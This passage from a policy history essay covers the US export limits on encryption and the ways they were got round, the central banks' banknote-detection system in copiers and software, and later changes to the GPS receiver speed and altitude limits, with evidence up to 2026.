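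Officials were slower to trust other kinds of business. They told two Washington lawyers they worried that a website's operator might itself be the target of an investigation (Baker and Fielding (1998), *Export Restrictions On SSL*). Baker had been the NSA's chief lawyer earlier in the decade. He and Fielding replied that the government already let some firms hold their own escrowed keys, and that asking such a firm for a key was no different in practice from asking it for the contents of its server. The officials conceded the point. In March 1999 the Commerce Department extended the scheme to online merchants, insurers, health care organisations and the overseas subsidiaries of American companies, as InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates* reported.

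The scheme was easy for customers, who had nothing to install or decide, but expensive for websites. VeriSign charged $895 a year for one of these certificates and $349 for an ordinary one. Cook (1999), who worked for a rival vendor, C2Net, explained in *Re: VeriSign OK'd for strong-crypto exports* that VeriSign could charge this much because browsers recognised few issuers. He also warned that the certificates expired every year, so a business that relied on them was exposed to any change in the rules. Green (1997), in *Re: Verisign gets export approval*, called the arrangement a "MASTER-OFF switch" in the heart of a business, since VeriSign could revoke a certificate at the government's request.

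The browser was the weak point because both the strong ciphers and the check that restricted them were on the user's own computer, so a user could change the browser without having to forge a certificate. By October 1997, less than four months after the announcement, an Australian programmer had released a free program called Fortify, which gave exported Netscape browsers "unconditional, full strength 128-bit cryptography" with any site that supported it.

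The scheme still had some effect, because each user had to find Fortify and run it, and those who did already cared about encryption. Most of the others probably stayed at 40 bits everywhere except at their bank. The government lost control over determined users, whom it had little hope of controlling anyway, but kept a weak default for the rest.

After the export rules changed in 2000, the special certificates helped only people with old browsers. The Cambridge page argued that such browsers had to be assumed too buggy for any sensitive use. It advised websites to refuse weak connections and recommend an upgrade. VeriSign was still promoting the certificates in 2009.

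### Breaking 40 bits, then 56

While Netscape and Microsoft were negotiating with officials, other people were attacking the limit itself by searching for keys in public.

| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | one $83,000 graphics computer at MIT | 8 days |
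| January 1997 | 40 bits | about 250 workstations at the University of California, Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | thousands of volunteers' computers, linked by the internet | several months |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | one purpose-built machine costing about $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | the same machine and nearly 100,000 networked computers | 22 hours |

Damien Doligez, a researcher at the computing institute INRIA, carried out the French search. Someone had published a recording of an order sent to Netscape's online shop in the secure mode, with an invented name and address, and challenged others to read it. Doligez found the key after searching slightly more than half of the possibilities. He said that many people had access to as much computing power as he had used.

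The demonstration had commercial effects. In *On 40-bit encryption*, Trei (2014) recalled taking part in another search in 1995, which used about 300 personal computers for three weeks. He wrote that 40-bit encryption became "a laughingstock" and that foreign demand for American security products collapsed. He was not impartial and was writing almost 20 years later, and the collapse was surely less complete than he described. But the National Research Council also found that foreign customers saw the American version as the standard and the export version as defective by comparison.

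In January 1996 seven cryptographers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of public-key encryption, published a report on minimum key lengths. They estimated that a hobbyist with a $400 programmable chip could find a 40-bit key in about five hours. A company with $300,000 could find a 56-bit key in 19 days with programmable chips, or in three hours with custom chips. They recommended at least 75 bits for new products, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

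The National Research Council's committee was less worried about 56-bit keys. Its report, published later that year, judged DES "good enough" for most purposes and likely to remain so for another decade, since only the best-funded and most determined organisations could sustain a search for a key. The committee based this judgement partly on the MIT result, scaled up by a factor of 65,536.

Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine to settle the question. Its more than 1,800 custom chips, each with many small circuits that only tested DES keys, together tested about 90 billion keys a second. The machine won a public contest in July 1998 after covering about a quarter of the possible keys. It was some 100,000 times faster than the MIT computer and cost three times as much. Part of the gap in speed arose because DES keys are easier to test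 in hardware than keys for RC4, the cipher the student attacked. Most of the rest came from the specialised chips, which an estimate based on the steady improvement of ordinary computers leaves out. If 40-bit keys had been equally easy to test, the machine would have tested them all in about 12 seconds.

### Foreign products, free software and the courts

Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm that opposed the controls, counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide in March 1996, including American ones, to show that encryption was available abroad. The National Research Council's committee doubted how much such counts proved. The firm had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products, and the brochures for several foreign ones described elementary mistakes, such as accepting a single-letter password as the key. American stand-alone products were probably no better on average.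 Foreign firms lacked strong encryption built into the word processors, browsers and operating systems that people bought for other reasons.

Free software began to fill that gap. In 1995 the Australian programmer Eric Young published a free version of SSL with full-strength ciphers, and makers of web servers outside the United States built on it. When Netscape released the source code of its browser in 1998, it had to remove the encryption first. Programmers in Australia put strong encryption back within days.

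Philip Zimmermann, an American, wrote the best-known free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), for encrypting email. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and it spread abroad from there. In 1993 Zimmermann learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The following year PGP's makers published its source code in printed books, which they could export lawfully, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

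U.S. officials treated printed source code differently from the same code on disk. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained printed source code, and the American edition came with a disk holding the same code. When Philip Karn, an engineer, asked whether he could export them, the State Department allowed the book and refused the disk. Cryptographers found this absurd because terrorists could type in the printed code. The National Research Council treated the officials' reasoning more fairly than most accounts do. Typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, and a policy of denial depends on several such obstacles, none of which needs to be decisive.

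Karn sued, and a federal court dismissed his case in March 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley who wanted to publish his own encryption program, also sued. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss his suit and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. If code is speech, requiring a licence before someone publishes it looks like censorship in advance. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the government sought a rehearing and then changed its rules before one took place. A third case, brought by the law professor Peter Junger, did not produce a ruling that code is protected speech until April 2000, after most of the controls had gone. The courts never struck down the export rules as a whole. Some participants thought the government retreated mainly because it feared losing the Bernstein case, but Trei preferred to credit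 several causes.

### The retreat

The government first tried allowing longer keys in exchange for access to them. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. Almost everyone who commented opposed it, and few people bought it. In 1995 officials offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved agent held copies of the keys.

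Vice President Al Gore announced a broader version of this bargain on 1 October 1996. Commercial encryption would move from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control, and makers could export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing key recovery, another name for key escrow. *On 40-bit encryption* (Bao, 2014) corrects Trei, who had remembered the increase to 56 bits as unconditional. The condition mattered a good deal to makers because they would have had to design, sell and defend a feature that their customers did not want, in return for a key length that cryptographers already considered too short.

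The bargain failed, and in September 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier.

In December 1998 American negotiators persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt common limits. Members would leave encryption of up to 56 bits uncontrolled, and mass-market products of up to 64 bits. This tightened controls in some countries, because the old lists had exempted mass-market software altogether. In principle, the agreement addressed foreign availability by binding the main foreign competitors. But public-domain software stayed exempt, and Israel, which had an active encryption industry, was not a member. In June 1999 the German government announced that it would promote strong encryption.

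Pressure also grew at home. A bill to lift most of the restrictions had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of these disputes by opponents of encryption controls. In August 1999 a committee that advised the president on exports recommended a limit of 128 bits for mass-market products. On 16 September the White House went further and promised to remove almost all restrictions on retail products, whatever the key length.

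The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After a single technical review, makers could sell encryption of any strength to individuals, companies and other non-government customers, except in countries under American embargo. Sales to foreign governments could still require a licence. People who published source code openly could export it without a review, but they had to notify the Commerce Department. Windows 2000 was Microsoft's first system to ship abroad with 128-bit encryption under these rules.

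### What the limit achieved

Officials had two reasons for limiting exports of strong encryption, according to the National Research Council. They wanted to delay its spread and use, knowing that their ability to read foreign messages would eventually decline. They also wanted to keep watch on the industry, which they could do because every firm that applied for a licence had to explain in detail how its product worked.

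On this view, officials worried about ordinary people using PGP by default, so the critics' favourite examples, of spies and terrorists who could obtain it, missed the point. The committee said that two copies of a good program abroad threatened nobody, but 20 million copies might. American intelligence agencies relied on sifting huge volumes of unencrypted traffic for the few messages that mattered. Encrypting most of that traffic, even with 40-bit keys, would have made the sifting vastly harder, because an agency has to decrypt a message before it can tell whether the message is interesting. The limit was therefore most useful when it led makers to leave encryption out or customers not to bother with it, and next most useful when it led them to use weak keys.

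The committee could test these claims well because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances. It agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American firms made over half of the world's information technology sales, and officials had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. But the committee could not tell how much of the delay the controls had caused. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could buy it freely, so indifference must have played a large part. Export rules did not affect major powers, which designed their own ciphers.

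The costs were just as hard to measure. Estimates of the market affected ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions. Individual cases were easier to judge. When an American bank wanted to export encryption for its branch in China, the State Department held up the licence because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. In another case, intruders copied files from a multinational's office in China, where export rules had made it difficult to install encryption. These cases harmed American companies, even though the policy was supposed to let them protect their secrets.

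The committee recommended that the government relax the controls without abolishing them. It wanted 56-bit DES to be easy to export at once and the threshold to rise as technology improved, which would have met the main technical objection to a fixed cap. It also wanted approved companies to get longer keys if they promised to hand over readable copies of messages on lawful request. Server-gated cryptography relied on a similar idea a year later. The committee was wrong to think that 56 bits would remain adequate for ten years.

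Officials had feared that strong encryption would quickly become universal, but ten years after the controls ended most web pages still loaded without encryption. Industry had warned that foreign rivals would take over its markets, but in January 2000 the American companies Microsoft and Netscape still supplied nearly all of the world's browsers.

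## Banknote detection in copiers, printers and software, from the 1990s to now

In the early 1990s, central banks were worried about counterfeiting on colour copiers. A counterfeiter with a printing press needs skill and equipment, and has to print a large batch of notes to recover the cost. In the United States, such batches were usually big enough for the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, to trace them to their source. Someone with access to an office copier can make a few notes at a time without those costs. The National Academies, in *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), estimated that office copiers produced $1 million in fake American notes in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and between $6 million and $8 million in 1992. The sums were small, but both they and the number of colour copiers were growing fast.

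The central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), which despite its name covers eleven rich countries, set up a Special Study Group on Modern Reproduction Technologies. It began in the early 1990s by investigating the threat from colour copiers and scanners, according to Mitchell's article *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended* in the trade newsletter Currency News. Engineers were then discussing two defences for copiers. A copier could recognise banknotes and refuse to copy them, or it could put an identifying mark on every copy so that police could trace the machine. Only the first is a built-in limit, because a copier that marks its copies can still copy banknotes.

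### Five small circles

Banknote designers already used patterns that look wrong when scanned too coarsely, because lines finer than the scanner can sample merge into false bands, an effect called aliasing. Murdoch, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, explained in the summary *Software detection of banknote images* (2006) that high-resolution machines defeated this defence. Central banks then added a pattern that copiers could detect automatically.

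*The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a one-page note from the same university, described the pattern and named it after the euro and the constellation Orion. The pattern consists of five circles, each about a millimetre across, and appears on pounds, euros, the old German marks and many other notes. The circles are usually yellow, but sometimes green or orange.

Kuhn pointed out that a machine can easily find the circles. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so they show up clearly in the blue part of a colour scan. A matched filter finds candidates by sliding a small template of a circle across the image and scoring the fit at each spot. The machine then checks whether any five candidates form the right pattern. Five points have ten distances between them, and all ten must match, so a page of random dots is unlikely to set off the detector.

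A mark like this also solves most of the updating problem of recognition limits. A copier that looks for the circles can recognise a note that did not exist when the copier was made, provided that the note's designers included the pattern. If it recognised notes by their portraits instead, it would need a picture of every note in the world and a new one after each redesign. But notes printed before the pattern came into use do not have it, and in some countries old notes stay valid for decades.

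### A watermark and a sealed component

The limit applied only to copiers, so a person could still scan a note at home, edit the image on a computer and print it on an ink-jet printer. According to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), fewer than 20 per cent of the counterfeiting operations shut down in the United States in 1995 had used digital processes, compared with 93 per cent in fiscal year 2001.

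On 8 May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised a group of central banks, then called SSG 2, to develop a system against counterfeiting with personal computers. The group had already begun asking manufacturers and software firms for support, and the governors called on the industry to help, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000). SSG 2 became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) and developed the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). Its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks in Basel.

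The CDS relies on a digital watermark from Digimarc, an American company. The watermark is a set of slight variations in an image that people overlook but a program can detect. Central banks build it into the artwork of their notes, so scans of the notes carry it too. Outside researchers had established by December 2004 that the software did not use the copiers' technique, according to the announcement of a lecture written with Ben Laurie, a security engineer, for a hackers' congress that month. EDRi, a European digital rights organisation, assumed that year that the software looked for the five circles, and many people still believe it does.

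Software makers receive the detector as a compiled library, which their programs can call but their programmers cannot easily read. Kevin Connor, who managed the image editor Photoshop for Adobe, said that even Adobe did not know how the library worked (Ulbrich, *Currency Detector Easy to Defeat*, Wired, 2004). By 2004 the system was also in the image editor Paint Shop Pro, HP printers and Canon scanners.

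Connor was concerned that the detector might slow Photoshop down, crash it, or mistake a picture of someone's grandmother for a $20 bill. Because hardly any of the images people open are banknotes, even a very low error rate can make many of the warnings wrong. Suppose that one image in 100,000 is a banknote and that the detector catches every one. If it also wrongly flags one harmless image in 100,000, half of its warnings will be mistakes. To reduce the mistakes to about one warning in a hundred, it can wrongly flag only one harmless image in ten million. Resemblance to a banknote is too vague a test to achieve this, since cheques, share certificates and play money all look a little like banknotes. A detector that looks for a hidden mark that almost never arises by chance is much more likely to succeed.

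When the detector finds a protected note, the program stops processing the image. A dialog box tells the user that the application does not support unauthorised processing of banknote designs and directs them to the central banks' website, which explains each country's rules on reproducing money. Some printers stopped after printing only an inch or so of the note, according to EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* (2004).

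### Why makers joined without a law

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) has grown from 27 members in 2004 to 36. The group's *About CBCDG* lists the central banks or note printers of 35 countries and the European Central Bank (ECB), but not those of China, India, Russia or Brazil.

The members both design the notes and distribute the detection library, an advantage that most people trying to block something harmful lack. If the watermark became hard to detect in some new ink, they could change the note, the library or both. But the arrangement ties them to one supplier, because the watermark is already on notes in circulation and switching would take years. That may be why the group renewed Digimarc's contract two years early, extending it to the end of 2029.

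The group has no power over the companies that make scanners and software, so it had to persuade them. According to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, leading makers cooperated because they recognised the harm that counterfeit money can do to their customers and the public. Nobody reimburses a shopkeeper who accepts a fake note. Connor made the same argument in a draft reply to angry customers, which appears among the internal e-mails in Foster's *Cat's out of the bag* (2004). He called counterfeit currency "a hot potato" and wrote that the person left holding it might be a Photoshop user.

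That may well have mattered to the companies, but joining was also easy. The central banks gave the code away, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), and Adobe said it slowed Photoshop by only a fraction of a second. Few customers would notice it. Confidentiality agreements kept the makers' names secret, so a company could take part without publicizing that its product blocked some jobs. If a company declined and the matter came out, it would have had to explain why it was willing to let people forge money with its products. Connor acknowledged another motive in his draft, writing that Adobe had tried to "largely satisfy government requests" without affecting normal use.

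Makers of GPS receivers could avoid a licensing rule by building in limits, but software makers gained no such exemption for adding banknote detection, at least on paper. Because the approach was voluntary, it had a wider reach. Ulead Systems, whose rival image editor also blocked currency, was a Taiwanese company, and Taiwan's central bank is not a member of the group. Makers could also refuse, and a Microsoft spokesman said that Windows did not contain the technology. CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* cites experts who called the arrangement one of the rare occasions when American technology companies had put outside code in commercial products at officials' request.

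Companies also had reason to think that a law might follow if they refused. The CBCDG said publicly that several countries were considering legislation, preferences in government purchasing and restrictions on imports. The threat was fairly specific in the European Union, where the ECB had asked OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, to consider a law requiring firms to build in protection. In May 2004 a spokeswoman for the European Commission told European Voice (2004), a Brussels newspaper, that the plan was "on ice" while officials waited to see whether voluntary agreements were enough. An ECB expert added that the bank and the Commission reserved the right to legislate if the talks failed.

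Later that year the ECB was again pressing for EU rules requiring manufacturers and importers to incorporate the system, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. In August EDRi relayed a newspaper report that a draft would appear before the end of the year. The EU does not seem to have adopted such rules, and the system still depends on agreements with manufacturers.

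A mandate would have been hard to write. The ECB wanted it to cover any equipment or software able to capture, transfer or manipulate digital images "for the purposes of counterfeiting". Any camera, scanner or drawing program can do these things, and the purpose depends on the user. The American journalist Declan McCullagh, quoted by EDRi, also objected that a mandate assumes that users cannot modify their software and that its maker is subject to European law, when neither is usually true of free or open-source software. Anyone can remove a check from a program whose source code is public, and a closed-source library would fit poorly in such a program anyway. The voluntary scheme has the same gap, but a law would have forced officials either to exempt free software or to ban some of it. Recent American bills on 3D printers, which copy the banknote model, have similar problems.

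### The dispute of January 2004

Adobe included the CDS in Photoshop CS but did not mention it in the instructions. Connor said the bankers had asked Adobe not to mention it. After the release, a customer complained in Adobe's online forum that the program behaved strangely with an image of a $20 bill.

On 7 January 2004 Connor wrote to Richard Wall, who represented the Bank of Canada in the CBCDG, that the outcry had begun, though it had taken "a little longer than I expected". He attached his draft reply and asked for approval. The next day Eugenie Foster, at the Federal Reserve, forwarded the exchange to colleagues there and at the Treasury and the Secret Service. She wrote that the situation was "unfolding much as we anticipated" and that Adobe's draft needed only minor edits. Adobe publicly acknowledged the technology on 9 January. The central banks had prepared a kit for answering journalists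 and telephone callers, but it included no statement suited to an online forum.

Many users objected in principle. Stephen Burns, who ran a Photoshop users' group in San Diego, told CBS News, in *Secret Software Angers Customers*, that governments should deal with counterfeiting themselves and keep their powers out of commercial software. Others feared that copyrighted or adult images would be blocked next. Connor replied that this was "not a step down the road towards Adobe becoming Big Brother". Adobe does not appear to have used the CDS for anything but money. Other uses would be difficult because the CDS detects a mark that central banks put on their banknotes. To have its images blocked in the same way, a film studio would need its own mark and companies willing to make products that detect it.

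Customers with lawful work had a stronger complaint. Countries allow some reproductions of banknotes, for example in advertisements, but the detector cannot distinguish an advertisement from a forgery. Jason Sheldon, a British graphic designer, told The Register that Photoshop blocked his work even though he had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce notes for his clients (*Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users*, 2004).

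The central banks' remedy was to supply approved images that the software would open. Connor's draft directed American customers to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, and told customers elsewhere to complain to their central bank if it offered nothing similar. The exception applies to particular images, whereas the special certificates for banks' websites applied to approved users. Adobe therefore has no list of trusted designers to keep and no unlocked copy of Photoshop that could leak. But a designer who wants a photograph of a crumpled note in a particular hand has to make do with whatever the central bank provides. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (March 2004) promised such images for every country where the technology restricts copying.

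Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, said Adobe should have told its customers prominently about the code, and he wondered how closely the company had been able to study it, since Adobe had not written it. If he were inclined to conspiracy theories, he said, he would ask what else the code was doing. The central banks answered that the system cannot track the use of a computer or imaging tool. In the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *CDS*, an official page of questions and answers, they also said independent testing had confirmed that the system did not affect privacy. They did not name the testers there, so most users had to take this on trust. Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer whose textbook had featured in the export disputes, called it a great system that did not affect privacy and said he could not think of any ill effects.

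The dispute also showed that secrecy had achieved little. Officials had refused to explain the system or name the products that contained it, because they said counterfeiters would try to defeat it. Within a week of Adobe's admission, Wired reported that the detector was easy to get round. Connor conceded that there were ways round it and probably always would be, and called it "probably not bulletproof protection". The secrecy delayed discovery by some months, but it also turned a minor restriction into a scandal. Two months later the central banks announced the CDS openly.

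### What the counterfeiting figures show

If the CDS worked well, fewer fake notes should reach the public. The ECB has published counts of counterfeits withdrawn from circulation since soon after the euro's launch. The table's figures for 2004 to 2008 are sums of the half-yearly counts in the ECB press release *Biannual information on euro banknote counterfeiting* (2009). Later figures come from the European Commission's *ex-ante evaluation* (2025), a staff paper on a programme to protect the euro. Those for 2022 and 2023 are calculated from the percentage changes that the Commission gives.

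| Year | Counterfeit euro notes withdrawn from circulation |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 594,000 |
| 2005 | 579,000 |
| 2006 | 565,000 |
| 2007 | 561,000 |
| 2008 | 666,000 |
| 2017 | 694,000 |
| 2022 | about 376,000 |
| 2023 | about 467,000 |
| 2024 | 554,000 |

The number of fakes found barely changed in the system's first four years and then rose. But the number of genuine notes grew much faster, from about 9 billion in 2004 to about 30 billion in 2024, so fakes found per million genuine notes fell from about 66 to about 18.

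Little of this fall can be credited to the CDS. The ECB introduced a second series of notes with better security features from 2013, and police forces learned to cooperate across borders. People also use cash differently. The Commission attributes the very low counts of recent years to the pandemic, and the number of notes in circulation includes a great many kept in drawers and safes, where they are unlikely to be swapped for fakes. Any effect of the CDS would also have been gradual, since people replace scanners and printers slowly and the old ones kept working.

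The counts also depend on who checks the notes. By 2013, professional cash handlers found more than 95 per cent of forged euro notes, according to Yves Timmermans, Belgium's representative in the CBCDG. Their share had grown as banks and shops installed note-checking machines, which the ECB began to regulate in 2010. With more machines, more fakes are found, so the count can rise while the number of fakes falls. Fakes are also found sooner, which stops them from changing hands again. The ECB warned in *Biannual information on the counterfeiting of the euro* (2004) that comparing its figures with those for other currencies could mislead, because values and patterns of circulation differ.

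American figures are also hard to use. The National Research Council put the rate at about 5 counterfeits per million notes in 2002, and about 30 per million for $100 notes. At about the same time, American officials estimated in a leaflet called *Deterrence Fact Sheet* that one or two notes in every 10,000 worldwide were fake, or 100 to 200 per million. The estimates may count different things, such as fakes found in a year and fakes in circulation at any moment, but they differ by a factor of at least 20, so they are too imprecise to show whether a system had halved counterfeiting. Both describe a time before Photoshop had the detector. The National Research Council credited the low American rate to new note designs, public education and vigorous policing.

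The rise in digital counterfeiting from under 20 per cent to 93 per cent is measured as a share of the operations that investigators shut down, so a student who printed ten notes counts the same as a gang that printed ten million dollars' worth. The figures show that many amateurs had taken up counterfeiting but give little indication of how much counterfeit money they made. They also end in 2001, three years before the central banks announced the CDS. They do suggest that the limit in copiers had not kept people from forging money, since they could use scanners and printers instead. Wall, of the Bank of Canada, said in 2004 that nearly all counterfeit currency in Canada came from personal computers and ink-jet printers.

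A better test would compare how often notes with the watermark and similar notes without it are counterfeited, or record how often the warning appears and what users do next. Police could also record whether the equipment they seize contains the detector. The central banks may have some of this information, but they do not appear to have published it. Since the system does not track users, nobody can count the people it is meant to deter, those who saw the warning and gave up.

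### A limit for casual offenders

In 2004 Schneier gave the system limited praise, saying that it "stops the casual counterfeiter". Officials had been worried about this kind of offender for some time. In *Is That Real?* (2006), the National Research Council described casual counterfeiters as a new class that had emerged over the previous 20 years with new copying technology. They work alone and have little or no traditional skill. A year later the council judged them the most significant threat to American currency, partly because they were so scattered.

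The best argument for the CDS is based on that scatter. Police are good at catching professionals, whose large batches leave a trail, but bad at catching a student who prints three $20 notes. The CDS will not stop a gang with its own press, but the student has spent little effort and may be acting on a whim, so a refusal with a reference to the law could be enough to stop them. The National Research Council likewise concluded in 2007 that each security feature on the notes themselves deters some classes of counterfeiter more than others. On this view, it matters little that the limit is easy to get round, because anyone who looks for a way round it is no longer a casual counterfeiter.

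The boundary between the two groups can shift, though. Once somebody publishes a way around the detector, an amateur only has to search for it, much as users of exported browsers only had to find Fortify. Some programs and older machines also lack the detector, so a casual counterfeiter may never encounter it. The central banks have improved coverage by putting it in scanners, editing software and printers, since a forger normally uses all three and any one of them may block the job.

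Amateurs also no longer have to make their own fakes. In an opinion of November 2025, the European Central Bank (2025) pointed to the growing supply of high-quality counterfeit euros and security features on the internet, and to production centres in Türkiye and China. Somebody who buys ready-made notes online never uses a scanner, so its detector makes no difference. In 2023, European police forces seized 393,556 fake euro notes before they reached circulation, almost 39 per cent more than the year before, and found nine secret print shops and a mint. The Commission reports that organised crime groups are still involved and that digital printing is growing among counterfeiters, which means that some of them have equipment that does not block banknote copying.

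The CDS is still worthwhile despite these limits, because it places little burden on anyone. The central banks pay for the code, users hardly notice it, and the people it obstructs unfairly are mostly designers who can often get a picture elsewhere. The ECB also tells the public to feel, look at and tilt a note, and most fakes fail that test. These checks matter more as printing improves. In 2007 the National Research Council's committee on currency expected amateurs to have the tools to duplicate almost any two-dimensional image within a decade, according to *What's in Your Wallet?*, an article in a photonics magazine. The committee's answer was to give notes optical features that a printer cannot reproduce.

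Another reason an imperfect limit suits counterfeiting is that each failure does little harm. When the detector misses a forger, a shop or a customer loses perhaps €20 or €50, the denominations that make up more than three-quarters of fakes. Stopping half of the amateurs would prevent roughly half of the damage amateurs do. The same limit would be a poor defence against a harm that one determined person could cause alone, because the people it stopped would be the ones least likely to cause it.

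## Later evidence on the GPS and encryption limits, 2014 to 2026

The central banks still maintain their banknote detector, but nobody was responsible for maintaining the limits on GPS receivers and encryption. Although American officials rewrote or dropped the rules behind both, the limits stayed in products people kept using. Enough has happened to those products since 2014 to compare how the two limits aged.

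### One number instead of two

The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) removed the figures of 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots from the Munitions List, as people who commented on a draft had asked. The change took effect that November. Fast receivers moved to the Commerce Department's list, where entry 7A105 covers receivers that are designed or modified for use in the air and can navigate at more than 600 metres per second. The entry has no altitude figure. The State Department said it had updated the old test to match the missile regime's annex.

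The new test is looser in some ways and tighter in another. It no longer covers receivers designed for ships or cars, whatever their top speed. A receiver that works at 35,000 metres but stops above 600 metres per second is now an ordinary civilian product, as balloonists had long wanted. But an airborne receiver that works at 700 metres per second needs a licence even if it stops at 18,000 metres, a combination the old clause allowed.

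Cost was one reason for the change. *U.S. Eases Export Regulations for GPS Receivers*, an article in the satellite navigation trade magazine *Inside GNSS*, reported the complaints about it. Eric Hirschhorn, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that companies under the arms rules had to pay a $250 fee on an item that sold for $200. They also paid at least $2,250 a year, even if they exported nothing. The law forbids the Commerce Department from charging for licences.

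The arms rules also covered a whole product if it contained one listed part, such as a commercial satellite with a listed receiver. Exporters called this the "see-through" rule. Hirschhorn wanted to reduce the incentive it gave foreign firms to "design out" American parts. After the change, a listed receiver no longer brought a civilian system under the arms rules if the maker built the receiver in before export.

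The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, estimated that treating commercial satellites as arms had cost American makers $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. Their share of the world market had fallen from 65 per cent to as low as 30. Those figures cover whole satellites and come from an interested party, and GPS receivers can account for only a small part of the loss. But they help to explain why the government rewrote the entire category, including the GPS clause.

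Some people asked the State Department to take amateur radio satellites off the Munitions List because they are harmless. It refused, saying that it preferred to control things by what they can do, not by what people use them for. A threshold limit also controls products by what they can do, so it causes the same trouble for harmless users who need performance above the threshold.

### The law since then

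In October 2016 the State Department moved military receivers from the spacecraft category to the one for guidance equipment, and extended the controls from GPS to every country's navigation satellites. The guidance category also uses the 600 figure to identify airborne military receivers that need extra care, according to Inside GNSS's *ITAR Controls on Military GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016). The Office of Space Commerce told makers in *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016) that the vast majority of civilian receivers fell outside the arms rules.

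In December 2018 the Commerce Department wrote out entry 7A105 in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018). The entry covers receivers designed or modified for missiles. It also covers receivers designed or modified for airborne use if they can navigate at speeds above 600 metres per second, can decrypt a signal reserved for governments, or have special defences against jamming. A note exempts equipment for civilian services from the decryption and anti-jamming criteria.

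The 2018 rule also corrected a mistake. In 2016, the State Department gave up control of some receivers with anti-jamming antennas, but the Commerce Department, which was supposed to take them over, forgot to update its list. Commerce expected the correction to produce 12 licence applications a year, so these rules directly affect very few exporters.

Kim (2022), in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, a briefing by a Commerce Department official to a government advisory board, describes the rules as of March 2022. The 600 figure still applied to civilian and military receivers. Typical commercial receivers came under a separate, much less restrictive entry, 7A994. Receivers for use on satellites had their own entry, and makers could export them to 37 allied countries without a licence. That removed most of the difficulty foreign satellite builders had faced in the 1990s. Kim did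 not expect another review of the military category for several years.

Makers have kept their built-in limits. The Trimble notice of July 2026 describes receivers that stop above 600 metres per second or above 18,000 metres. The speed limit matches the current rule, which is a simpler explanation for it than any reading of the old clause. The altitude limit matches nothing in entry 7A105. An altitude cut-off alone used to keep a receiver off the Munitions List, but it does not keep one out of the current American entry. A speed cut-off alone does.

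Trimble gives no reason for keeping the limit. Another country's rules or a customer might still require it, but more likely nobody has had a reason to remove it, since so few customers would benefit. The 1,000-knot limit in the other version of the notice supports this explanation, because it is stricter than the law has required since 2014.

### Drones far below the threshold

In the winter after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Ukrainian drone specialist Pavlo Kaschuk opened a captured Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone weighing about 30 pounds, for a CBS News crew. He removed a module with a chip bearing the logo of u-blox, the Swiss firm whose receivers had become popular with balloonists, and said the drone could not navigate without the chip. CBS News' *Russia is bombarding Ukraine with drones guided by U.S.-made technology* adds that the Ukrainian government showed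 the network's reporters similar parts from the American companies Maxim and Microchip, taken from Russian drones and from Iranian drones that Russia had modified.

Speed and altitude limits could not have stopped any of these drones. The Shahed-136, the Iranian attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran-2, cruises at roughly 50 metres per second and usually stays below 4,000 metres. The Orlan-10 is slower. A receiver would cut out at 12 times the Shahed's speed under the current limit and at 10 times under the old one. Russia's newer jet-powered models are faster but still fly below the speed of sound, which is about 340 metres per second near the ground. These drones are similar to the cruise missiles that the 1995 RAND study had expected to become the main hostile use of GPS, but they are smaller and cheaper.

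Lowering the speed threshold would not have helped. Light aircraft fly at about 60 metres per second, the fastest trains exceed 80 and airliners cruise at about 250. A receiver that stopped working at 50 metres per second would fail at all these speeds but still guide an Orlan drone. The receiver's measurements cannot distinguish a drone heading for a power station from a small aeroplane heading for an airfield.

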